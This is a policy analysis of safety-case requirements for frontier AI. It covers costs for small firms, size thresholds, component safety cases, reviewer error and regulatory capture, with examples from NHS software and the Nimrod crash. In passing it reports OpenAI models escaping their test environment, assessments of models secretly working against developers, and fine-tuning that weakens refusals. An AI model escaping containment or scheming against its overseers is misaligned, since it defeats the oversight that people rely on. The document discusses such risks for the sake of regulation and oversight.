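Builders also found it hard to predict whether they would get approval. The approval rate for new buildings rose from 39% to 92% over the same year. At the earlier rate, a company that applied in 2025 had to plan for a probable refusal. Approval is still harder to get for work inside existing high-rises. Between April and June 2026, the Building Safety Regulator made 237 decisions on such work and approved 73% of the applications. Another 299 applications were invalid or withdrawn.

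A 22-week wait would be very long for an AI developer that releases a model every six months. The regulator could shorten it by commenting on early drafts.

### Why fixed costs hurt small firms

As an illustration, suppose a safety case takes ten staff-years at $300,000 each, or $3 million. That is 0.6% of revenue for an AI company that earns $500 million a year and 30% for one that earns $10 million. To spend only 0.6% of its revenue, the smaller company would have to produce its safety case for $60,000, which would pay for about ten weeks of one employee's time. British train operators paid far less than $3 million for their safety cases, but engineers had understood the dangers of railways for generations.

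Monitoring is fairer to small firms than a fixed cost because its cost rises with use. Suppose one company has revenue of $500 million, another has $10 million, and both spend 30% of it on computing. If monitoring adds 20% to computing costs, the larger company pays $30 million and the smaller one $600,000, which is 6% of revenue for each. Designing the monitoring system is a fixed cost, but a small firm could buy a system from a supplier.

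Official estimates for health software in England follow the same pattern. In an impact assessment for the *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, the Department of Health and Social Care (2024) estimated what suppliers would pay to meet new standards for exchanging data. The standards aren't about safety, but a supplier has to improve its product and then pay to prove that it complies. The table gives the estimates for suppliers that don't already meet the standards. Small suppliers have 10 to 49 employees and medium-sized ones have 50 to 499.

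| Cost over ten years | Small supplier | Medium-sized supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules | £521 | £521 |
| Updating the software | £82,500 | £330,000 |
| Accreditation | £151,060 | £151,060 |
| Accreditation as a share of the total | 65% | 31% |

The medium-sized supplier pays four times as much as the small one to update its software, but both pay the same for accreditation. The department considered exempting small firms but decided against it because health systems can't exchange data reliably if some suppliers ignore the standard. It planned to help small firms by providing simple guidance and introducing the standard gradually, and put off deciding how to reduce accreditation costs. Suppliers told officials in a survey that they might pass a large part of their costs on to hospitals and other customers.

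### Safety cases for health software

England already requires safety cases for health software, under a standard that the National Health Service (NHS) introduced in 2009 and that is now called DCB0129. The software's maker must look for ways its product could harm patients, keep a log of these hazards and appoint a clinician as its safety officer. It then summarises its argument and evidence in a clinical safety case report. A hospital that uses the product must write a second safety case, under another standard, DCB0160, about the risks in its own setting.

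A manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, which helps an established supplier with 50 hospitals much more than a new one with two. The 2019 review *Why does the NHS struggle to adopt eHealth innovations?* found that small and medium-sized firms dominate the sector and that many lack the capacity to meet the NHS's technical and clinical standards. The Department of Health and Social Care counted only three small IT suppliers affected by its data standards, but it was probably counting a narrower market that excluded most makers of health apps.

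The main study of compliance is *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025). In early 2025, they sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many digital products each organisation used and how many of those products had the required safety cases. 204 organisations replied, and 178 gave figures, which covered 14,747 deployments. A product that ten hospitals use counts as ten deployments. Among deployments with enough data, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. About a quarter had one from the manufacturer.

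Oskrochi and colleagues counted the documents that hospitals had on record and did not separate large suppliers from small ones, so these poor numbers don't show that small suppliers failed to write safety cases. One organisation said it didn't request the manufacturer's safety case because "suppliers should provide this by default", and the organisation didn't record whether they had. Another asked for safety cases and found that some suppliers had none and understood the standard poorly.

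Hospitals also lack people to do the work. A follow-up that BMJ Group published in August 2026 found that NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, had an average of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers. The first study found an average of 107 digital products per trust, so each officer would be responsible for about 82 of them. Many officers had other duties.

Thirteen organisations had both safety cases for every product they used, and the largest of these organisations used 50. This suggests that many suppliers can produce the documents when a customer insists, although these organisations may have bought from larger suppliers.

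Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that two of the study's four authors work at the company Curistica, one as head of safety and the other as founder and clinical safety officer. They have a professional interest in stricter enforcement, but the figures came from the NHS organisations.

There is less evidence on how much the standard burdens small suppliers. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers in the first half of 2025. Some participants thought smaller, innovative companies might find compliance particularly hard, and NHS England asked the public how its guidance could help these companies. The published summary gives no figure for the cost of compliance. All 11 groups wanted to keep the standards mandatory,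 though people whose careers are built on a standard are unlikely to want it abolished.

Weak enforcement also puts small firms that comply at a disadvantage. A startup that pays for a clinician and a safety case competes for contracts with suppliers that have paid for neither, and hospitals often don't check. Exempting small firms would spare the startup the expense, but enforcing the rule against everyone would protect patients better.

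### Thresholds based on size

Legislators can spare small AI companies the fixed cost by setting a threshold. New York's original RAISE bill and California's SB 1047 covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training. Salib (2025) argues in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* that very few startups have that much to spend, and those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. The $3 million safety case in the example above would add 3% to a $100 million training bill.

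Legislators can also use revenue or the amount of computing, and each measure fails in a different way.

| Threshold | Advantage | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | Exempts firms with few sales | Misses a company that has raised $2 billion but sells nothing |
| Spending on training | Exempts firms that can't afford a large training run | Misses more dangerous models as computing gets cheaper |
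| Amount of computing | Doesn't depend on a company's finances or the price of computing | Covers poorer firms as computing gets cheaper |

If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years. A spending threshold of $100 million would no longer cover it, even though the model would be just as dangerous. A computing threshold would still cover it, and would therefore apply to companies with a quarter of the money. Neither threshold would cover a developer that used better methods to build a dangerous model with little money and computing.

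The harm a model can do doesn't depend on who owns it, so a legislature concerned about disasters has good reason to prefer a threshold based on computing power or tested capabilities. It could then help a poor company that crosses the threshold, for example by paying for its review. Small firms would still have to pay to test their models under a capability threshold.

A company just below a revenue threshold may try to stay there. This matters little if the threshold is high. If it is $500 million, a firm near it would save 0.6% of its revenue by avoiding a $3 million safety case, which is hardly worth turning customers away for. If it is $10 million, a firm near it would save 30%, and some firms would probably stop growing or split in two.

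### Lighter duties and templates

A regulator could reduce the duties on small firms instead of exempting them. NHS England's focus groups widely supported scaling the duties to risk, as regulators do with classes of medical devices. A small supplier would then have fewer duties if its product were low-risk, but the full set if it were dangerous.

Someone has to decide which class a product belongs to, and NHS trusts appear to have been inconsistent in a similar task, judging which products their safety standards cover. Some trusts told Oskrochi and colleagues that they used only three such products, while others reported more than 1,000. One counted only its five core patient record systems. If AI developers classified their own models, the decision would often fall to the firms that gain most from a low class.

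Templates would cut costs for everyone. If a template reduced the work from ten staff-years to two, the safety case would cost $600,000, which is 6% of revenue for the smaller company and 0.12% for the larger one. The smaller company would save a great deal, but it would still spend 50 times as large a share of its revenue as the larger one.

Templates also make it easier to produce a safety case without thinking about safety. Oskrochi and colleagues mention NHS safety cases that were barely adapted templates, and others that hospitals had copied from elsewhere without considering local conditions. Their study counted any safety case on record without judging its quality, so the share of products with a good one is probably below 17.3%. A small AI firm with ten weeks to spend on a safety case would also be tempted to copy one or barely adapt a template. Templates should therefore require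 test results from the firm's own system and an explanation of why they are relevant.

### Reusing the model developer's safety case

Most small AI firms build products on a model that someone else trained. They would save the most if the model's developer supplied a component safety case, which covers one part of a system and which customers can use in their own safety cases. Engineers already work this way with parts for cars and railways. The supplier states what it has shown about the part and under what conditions this holds, and the customer shows that its product meets those conditions.

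The health software standard DCB0129 has a similar rule. A manufacturer must give its safety case report to the organisation that receives the product, which can be another manufacturer, as Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) explains. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* tells health organisations they can request the documents and should get them.

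Frontier AI developers don't currently supply component safety cases, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers what this means for a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people. RobotCorp wants to write its software with a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that scheming by the model couldn't cause severe harm, and Barrett and colleagues tried to use it as a component safety case.

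The attempt failed, mainly because Google DeepMind had written the safety case for its own use of the model. The case relied on Google's staff and systems to oversee the model, but a customer buys the model without that oversight. The two companies also had different acceptance criteria. Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep its losses below $10 million. Google DeepMind's own authors and outside reviewers had also raised objections that nobody had resolved.

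The team therefore had to design new controls for RobotCorp and begin a safety case based on them. Four people worked for 12 weeks, with help from a team leader and the person who had developed their method. They ended with an incomplete safety case that had no real evidence for the new controls. They had also switched from asking whether to use the agent to an easier question, whether to invest in more controls. RobotCorp is imaginary and this was a single trial, but a real firm with ten employees would struggle to spare four of them for 12 weeks.

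Barrett and colleagues want frontier developers to publish the conditions under which their safety claims hold, an analysis of how the model can fail, and test results for a specific version. The savings could be large. Suppose 1,000 customers each spend $200,000 investigating the same model, for a total of $200 million. If the developer spent $3 million on a component safety case that cut each customer's cost to $50,000, the combined total would fall to $53 million.

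A component safety case would still leave customers with work to do. The most useful kind would show either that the model can't cause serious harm in any setting or that it is trustworthy in every setting. Barrett and colleagues expect the first argument to fail for the most capable models, and they know of no developer that has made the second. Developers would probably have to attach conditions, such as running a monitor, and customers would pay to meet them. Customers would also have to repeat their checks after updates. In the RobotCorp example, the safety case covers three months, and a change from Gemini 2.5 to a newer version requires a new check before the agent can add code again.

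### Fine-tuning, open weights and contracts

Some firms fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular job. The developer in the worked example allowed for further training with up to a tenth of the original computing power. If the original training took 10²⁶ operations, a small firm that adds 10²² is far inside that margin, and the developer's inability argument should still hold. Arguments that depend on safeguards are less secure, because a little extra training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A regulator could ask the firm to retest the safeguards and argue only about what it changed, but the firm can't do that unless it can read the original safety case.

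Open-weight developers let anyone download their models. If a model is no more capable than those already available for free, its developer can argue at fairly low cost that releasing it adds little risk. The developer of a more dangerous model loses control of the copies once people download them, and spending more money can't fix that. A safety case requirement might then amount to a ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models. That could be justified, but it would also hurt small firms that use open models to avoid paying a frontier developer.

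Even if the law exempts other small firms, their customers could demand safety cases in contracts. DCB0129 now reaches many suppliers this way. NHS England says health organisations' current legal duty is to "have regard to" the safety standards. Since February 2026, the government has had the power to bind IT suppliers directly, and NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use such powers. The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service says in *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* that, for now, hospitals and other buyers routinely check for DCB0129 compliance during procurement, although Oskrochi and colleagues found that many had no record of it. The NHS also updated its general assessment form for digital products in April 2026. McCarron warns suppliers in *New NHS Digital Technology Assessment Criteria* that the update changes both their compliance burden and what buyers expect of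 them.

Exempting small firms from a legal requirement would not spare them the work of showing that their products are safe, because customers such as hospitals need to know this whatever the size of the supplier. A standard form would reduce that work if customers all accepted the same safety case, since the supplier would write it only once. Answering separate questions from 40 customers, at five days each, would take 200 working days, most of a year for one employee.

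### Would a requirement protect large companies?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it entrenches large companies, because they can afford compliance costs that keep competitors out. Salib's article replies to three of these critics. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein warned that SB 1047 might burden smaller open-source developers more than large companies that keep their models closed. Kevin Frazier argued that the penalties in the RAISE bill might be too large for small companies and too small for big ones.

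Salib concedes that a compliance burden hurts a startup more than an established company, but points out that this is true of every law. He thinks a $100 million threshold deals with most of the problem. He is right about the cost of the documents, since a company that can't afford $3 million for a safety case couldn't have paid to train a frontier model.

His reply is less convincing for a law that requires approval before release. The bills he defended required companies to publish a safety plan and take reasonable care, but let them choose their own safeguards and release models without waiting for permission. Suppose an established developer and a challenger both wait 22 weeks for a decision. The established developer keeps selling its previous model. The challenger has nothing else to sell and spends $10 million a month on staff and computing, so the wait costs it about $50 million,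 many times the price of its safety case. A refusal could bankrupt it. A regulator that wants to preserve competition should worry more about slow and unpredictable decisions than about the length of the document.

Large companies could gain another advantage over firms that build on their models. A frontier developer that sells its own coding agent has all the test records it needs to write a safety case for that agent, while a small competitor building on the same model lacks them. If hospitals and manufacturers demand safety cases for AI products, the frontier developer could win contracts simply because it controls the evidence. Exempting small firms from the law wouldn't help, since the demand would come from customers. Legislators could reduce this advantage by requiring frontier developers to supply component safety cases to everyone who builds on their models.

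## Dependence on the reviewer's judgment

A safety case can pass because the system is safe or because the reviewer missed a flaw. Outsiders usually can't tell which, so the value of requiring safety cases depends heavily on how reviewers work, how often they make mistakes and whom they work for.

### A review, step by step

In the worked example, an imaginary developer argues that its model lacks the ability to cause 1,000 deaths. The reviewer first checks the developer's list of dangers for gaps by comparing it with past incidents and other developers' lists. Nobody can prove that such a list is complete, so each reviewer has to decide when to stop looking. A reviewer who used to defend power companies from attacks might notice that the developer considered a single attacker but not a hundred attackers using the model in the same week, while a biologist might miss this and find a different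 gap.

Next, the reviewer assumes all the evidence is true and asks whether each conclusion follows from it. The developer argues that its model solved few hacking exercises and therefore couldn't help an amateur attack the power grid. One reviewer may accept this because a real attack is harder than the exercises. Another may object that an amateur needs help only with the steps they can't do alone, and that the few exercises the model solved may cover those steps. Both positions are reasonable, and the scores can't show which is right.

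The reviewer then checks the evidence itself. Suppose the developer is allowed to call the model harmless if it solves no more than 10 of 40 exercises, and the model has a 30% chance of solving each one. It will solve 12 on average, but in about 31% of runs it will solve 10 or fewer. A developer that runs the test three times has about a 67% chance of getting at least one score of 10 or lower. A reviewer who asks for the records of every run will catch this, but it may not be apparent from the final report alone.

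Finally, the reviewer decides whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. Suppose the yearly risk is below the criterion of 1 in 10 million if the argument is sound, and the reviewer is 90% confident that it is. If it is unsound, they guess that the risk could be 1 in 1,000. The 10% doubt then adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the criterion. To approve, they would need to be at least 99.99% confident in the argument, which is hard to justify for a new technology. A colleague with the same 90% confidence would approve if they thought the risk would be only 1 in 10 million even if the argument were unsound.

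Factors that no standard mentions also influence reviewers. *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases* lists the novelty of the argument, the experience of the people involved and the scale of the system, and notes that these often stay implicit.

### Two reviewers of the same argument

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. One supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, another covered the management of all European airspace, and the third concerned a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, then agreed on which of their objections were right.

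| Safety case | Fallacies reviewer A found | Fallacies reviewer B found | Found by both | Different fallacies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The reviewers had only 8 of the 45 fallacies in common. Part of the gap arose because the aircraft spacing case repeated one bad inference 15 times, and reviewer B marked every instance while reviewer A stopped after the first few. But agreement is even lower if that inference is counted once. A then found 12 different problems and B found 4, and the repeated inference was the only one they shared.

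Some of the fallacies were serious. The aircraft spacing case gave four reasons why the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of them showed only that somebody had specified parts of the training. Both reviewers caught the fallacy in the whole-airspace case, which argued that the airspace was safe because each region was safe, without considering handoffs of aircraft between controllers in different regions.

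Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to measure agreement between reviewers. Neither reviewer was an expert on air traffic or geology, and Reviewer A had more training in logic. The two airspace documents were preliminary, and a bad argument doesn't mean the system is dangerous. The study is still good evidence that careful readers notice different flaws, but it can't show how often reviewers approve unsafe systems.

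A regulator could use such differences to estimate how many flaws both reviewers missed. In the whole-airspace case, B found 4 of A's 10 fallacies, which suggests that B catches about 40% of all fallacies. If the 8 that B found are 40% of the total, there are about 20, or 6 more than the two reviewers found together. The estimate assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that every flaw was equally easy to see. Neither is quite true, and reviewers tend to miss the same hard-to-see flaws, so the real number is probably higher.

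### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a regulator receives 20 safety cases in a year and 4 of them are inadequate. A reviewer catches 75% of the inadequate ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. The regulator then adds a second reviewer with the same error rates, who can veto any approval. The table shows the average results.

| | Inadequate cases approved | Good cases approved | Share of approved cases that are inadequate |
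|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| One reviewer | 1 | 14.4 | 6.5% |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 0.25 | 13 | 1.9% |
| Two reviewers who make the same errors | 1 | 14.4 | 6.5% |

The independent second reviewer removes three quarters of the remaining bad approvals, but raises the number of good cases refused from 1.6 to about 3. A second reviewer who thinks exactly like the first catches no additional mistakes, so the money spent on that reviewer is wasted. Most real pairs are between these two extremes, and a regulator can make them more independent by choosing people with different training and employers and by giving them their own access to the system. Access matters because two people who rely on the same evaluation report will both miss a mistake that the testers made and left out of it.

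The results also depend on what developers submit. If 10 of the 20 cases were inadequate, the same single reviewer would approve an average of 2.5 of them and 9 of the good ones, so 22% of the approved cases would be inadequate. A regulator's results could therefore get much worse even if the quality of its reviews stayed the same, for example because developers had learned to submit weak cases in the hope that some would be approved.

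### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. It started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

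Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reproduces the inquiry's summary, which traces the decades-old danger in the design partly to equipment that British Aerospace added in about 1979 and 1989. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

The aircraft also had a safety case, which military regulations had required since September 2002. It was meant to find potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

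He criticised all three organisations involved:

- BAE Systems wrote the first two phases and bore "substantial responsibility". It had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified.
- The Ministry of Defence was the customer, and its project team wrote the third phase. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the ministry accepted the contractor's work with little review or challenge.
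- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It bore "a share of responsibility", according to the passages in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

A reviewer who did not understand fuel systems could have refused this safety case just by counting the hazards that nobody had finished assessing.

BAE Systems replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ said it would study the report and learn from it. BAE's point about the fire is fair, but it is a poor defence of the safety case, which should have dealt with leaking fuel near hot pipes whether or not that destroyed XV230.

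Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that most of the people involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. If the fleet had a 2% chance each year of losing an aircraft this way, it would still have had about a 55% chance of going 30 years without such a loss. The aircraft were also ageing, and the air force was using them more heavily than before. The Ministry of Defence had paid for several reviewers, but they all started from the same assumption, so the result was close to the bottom row of the table above.

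The organisation was also under strain. In a 2013 speech, which the Judiciary of England and Wales published as *Piper 25*, Haddon-Cave described funding cuts and a major reorganisation at the ministry, and said that outsourcing the safety case had produced a large amount of paper. He found faults in a significant proportion of other military safety cases too, but he didn't recommend abolishing them. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six principles for safety cases: they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. "Home-grown" directly addressed the outsourcing, since the people who operate an aircraft learn less from a document that somebody else wrote.

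### Confirmation bias

Haddon-Cave mainly blamed poor work, but Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the task itself can mislead people who work well. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, because people find hazards by looking for them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that these criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's, who wanted safety cases to be about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

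The bias could spread to the regulator. If a safety case has chapters on cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, the reviewer will check those and may never think of a fourth danger. Leveson's critics doubt that this happens much. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why civil aviation didn't suffer badly from the same bias, since the American regulator lets some manufacturers' engineers approve designs on its behalf. A contributor to another discussion on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated it.

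These are the impressions of experienced engineers, and no one had measured the bias in either system. Later events have also weakened Ladkin's example. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a committee of the US House of Representatives later concluded that letting Boeing's own staff act for the regulator had created conflicts of interest that endangered passengers. That finding supports half of his argument, however, because Boeing was certifying the aircraft against detailed rules, which shows that reviewers can adopt a manufacturer's point of view without a safety case.

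Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reject some of the criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further, citing research suggesting that writing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. If so, a regulator shouldn't rely on the writer's good intentions, and should have someone else look for danger before it decides.

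### Numbers and scores

Some researchers want reviewers to state their confidence as a number. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using an inability argument about cyberattacks. They had language models act as a panel of experts who give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. They found confidence difficult to quantify, but thought the attempt improved the safety case. A panel of language models is cheap and easy to repeat, but it is likely to resemble the bottom row of the table, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

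Graydon and Holloway, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, are more sceptical. They knew of little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results when ordinary safety engineers used it. The inventors of these methods rarely tested them with controlled experiments or past cases, and usually gave a single example in which the answer looked plausible.

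The cyber branch of the worked example has five sub-claims, and its conclusion needs all of them. A reviewer's overall confidence in the conclusion depends on how the doubts about the sub-claims are related. If the reviewer is 90% confident in each one, the overall confidence is 59% if the doubts are independent (0.9 to the fifth power), 90% if a single mistake would defeat all five, and 50% if at most one sub-claim can be false at a time. Nobody has data on which of these is closest. A developer could also raise the first figure from 59% to 66% by leaving out one sub-claim, even though this would weaken the argument. The individual estimates are still useful, because a reviewer who writes down 70% for one sub-claim and 95% for another shows the developer where to do more work.

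A scoring rubric avoids the multiplication, because the reviewer grades the document on a fixed list of questions and gives reasons for each grade. In December 2025, researchers graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria and published the quotations and reasoning behind each score. If two reviewers graded a safety case this way, they could see which questions they disagreed on. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought of, and an average can hide a fatal flaw. A safety case that got full marks on nine of ten equally weighted criteria and zero for the completeness of its hazards would score 90%, even though it might have missed the most important hazard. A regulator should therefore set a minimum score for each essential criterion and refuse any case that falls below one, whatever its total.

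### OpenAI's dissenters and vetoes

A written counter-argument, such as the dissent report in OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs, assigns someone the job that Leveson wants done. 卜 reports that the dissenter must also make their own assessment of the risk, which is harder to dismiss than a list of small complaints. The performance evaluation of the senior leader in charge of the run covers the safety case and any incidents. The board's safety committee can also see the documents.

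If three of the leaders who can veto a run made independent errors at the rates in the table, they would approve only 1 in 64 inadequate cases. Their errors can't be fully independent, since they work for the same company, read the same documents and face the same release dates. A veto is still better than a majority vote, because one worried person can stop the run.

It is unclear whether anyone would use a dissent report under pressure. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised an alarm with top executives months before the company's models escaped from their test environment in July. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time. The guidelines came two months after the escape. They would have required someone to answer such a warning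 in writing if it had appeared in a dissent report, but they would not have removed the deadline.

### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders who work inside a company can see what it sees without depending on it for a career. On September 12, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in November, named four organisations:

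- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's tests may have missed.
- Transluce will judge the quality of the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

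Transluce's access to OpenAI is much narrower than an employee's, and Transluce says the two are not comparable. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks on site with access to a handful of models, the models' unedited written reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the people, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it takes no payment, keeps editorial control, will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and will give the full report to the safety committee of OpenAI's board.

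Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish a tip from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a tip, Apollo can report that it declined. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

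Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots", which a reviewer needs when checking whether a list of hazards is complete. OpenAI replies in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI started the programme voluntarily, but agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than assessment.

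The criticism about access is right, but a bigger limit is that the assessors can only advise OpenAI, which makes the decision. The second reviewer in the example reduced bad approvals because they had a veto. An assessor who reports a flaw only after the training run has ended can help with the next safety case but can't stop the current one. A regulator could give the assessors much more influence by requiring their report before it decides and by settling disputes over access.

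### The October dismissals

OpenAI announced on October 9 that it had "parted ways" with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. This is directly relevant to review because Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme and Korbak was its technical contact with METR during the investigation of the July escape.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It gave no details of the violations.

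The researchers dispute this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they never knowingly went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak was told that the reason was his communication with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job and that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and asked the IT department to end her access when she no longer needed it. The department failed to do so, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

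OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A company developing dangerous models has secrets worth protecting and can have good reasons to keep a personnel matter private. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they have an obvious interest in being believed.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. The letter warns that colleagues are now "left guessing where the line is". Someone who has to write a dissent report may reasonably wonder whether to ask METR about a doubt, and may decide not to. The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to outside assessors and to set out clearly how staff may work with them. Clear rules would also make it easier for OpenAI to show that an employee had broken one. A regulator that relies on internal dissent would also have to protect dissenters by law and give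 them a confidential way to reach its own reviewers.

### Staffing the regulator

If the company's own reviewers can't be fully independent, the regulator needs people who can review safety cases, and there aren't many. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, describe reviews as manual, labour-intensive and dependent on expensive expertise, and propose software to help reviewers find bad reasoning. Such software could flag a claim that has no evidence, but it would be much less help in finding hazards the safety case leaves out.

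Suppose eight developers each submit four safety cases a year, and each review takes three experts eight weeks. The 32 reviews would take 768 weeks of work. If an expert works 44 weeks a year, the regulator needs 17 or 18 experts, and twice as many if it wants a second, independent team. That is a small office by government standards, but the companies under review want to hire the same people, usually for much more money.

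A regulator with only 10 experts could review 18 of the 32 cases properly and leave 14 developers' releases waiting until the next year, or it could review all 32 by giving each under 14 weeks of work instead of 24. The first choice leads to delays like those at England's Building Safety Regulator. The second is harder for the public to notice and probably more dangerous, because a tired reviewer can still approve a case. To avoid both, ministers can limit the requirement to the most capable models, charge developers a levy to pay for reviewers, or borrow specialists from security agencies and universities.

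Expertise also goes out of date. OpenAI says safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, partly because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability. A reviewer who understood last year's models may not know what to ask about this year's, so the regulator has to keep giving its staff time away from reading documents to work with new systems.

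### Capture of reviewers and rule-makers

Regulatory capture usually happens without bribery. Reviewers may spend months with a developer's engineers, get most of their information about the model from those engineers, and hope to work for the developer one day. If the regulator comments on early drafts of a safety case, it may also be reluctant to reject the final version, because that would suggest its earlier advice was poor. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the same people will meet repeatedly.

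Regulators can make this less likely by rotating reviewers between companies, having a fresh team look at the final draft, and making staff wait before taking a job with a firm they have reviewed. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, so companies evidently accept such conditions. A levy that every developer pays regardless of the outcome gives the regulator no financial reason to approve, whereas an auditor that a developer chooses and pays could lose its next contract after a refusal.

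Companies can influence specific rules as well as the officials who apply them, although critics sometimes treat capture as a reason to prefer such rules, which leave an official less room to be lenient. Companies know the technology best, so officials ask them for advice, and they can recommend a test that their own models already pass or a safeguard that only they can afford. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, a presidential commission criticised the American regulator for relying on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's main lobbyist. In AI, Anthropic's staff drafted a federal bill that would have governed the company.

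A captured rule does more damage than a single lenient approval because it applies to every developer and can last for years. It is also easier to discover, since anyone can read it, and rivals and campaigners can object before it takes effect. A lenient review may stay confidential until something goes wrong. An acceptance criterion that legislators debate in public would reduce the danger of lenient reviews, because a reviewer who wanted to be lenient with a company would at least have to explain how its safety case met a standard that neither of them wrote.

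## What the public and outside experts can see

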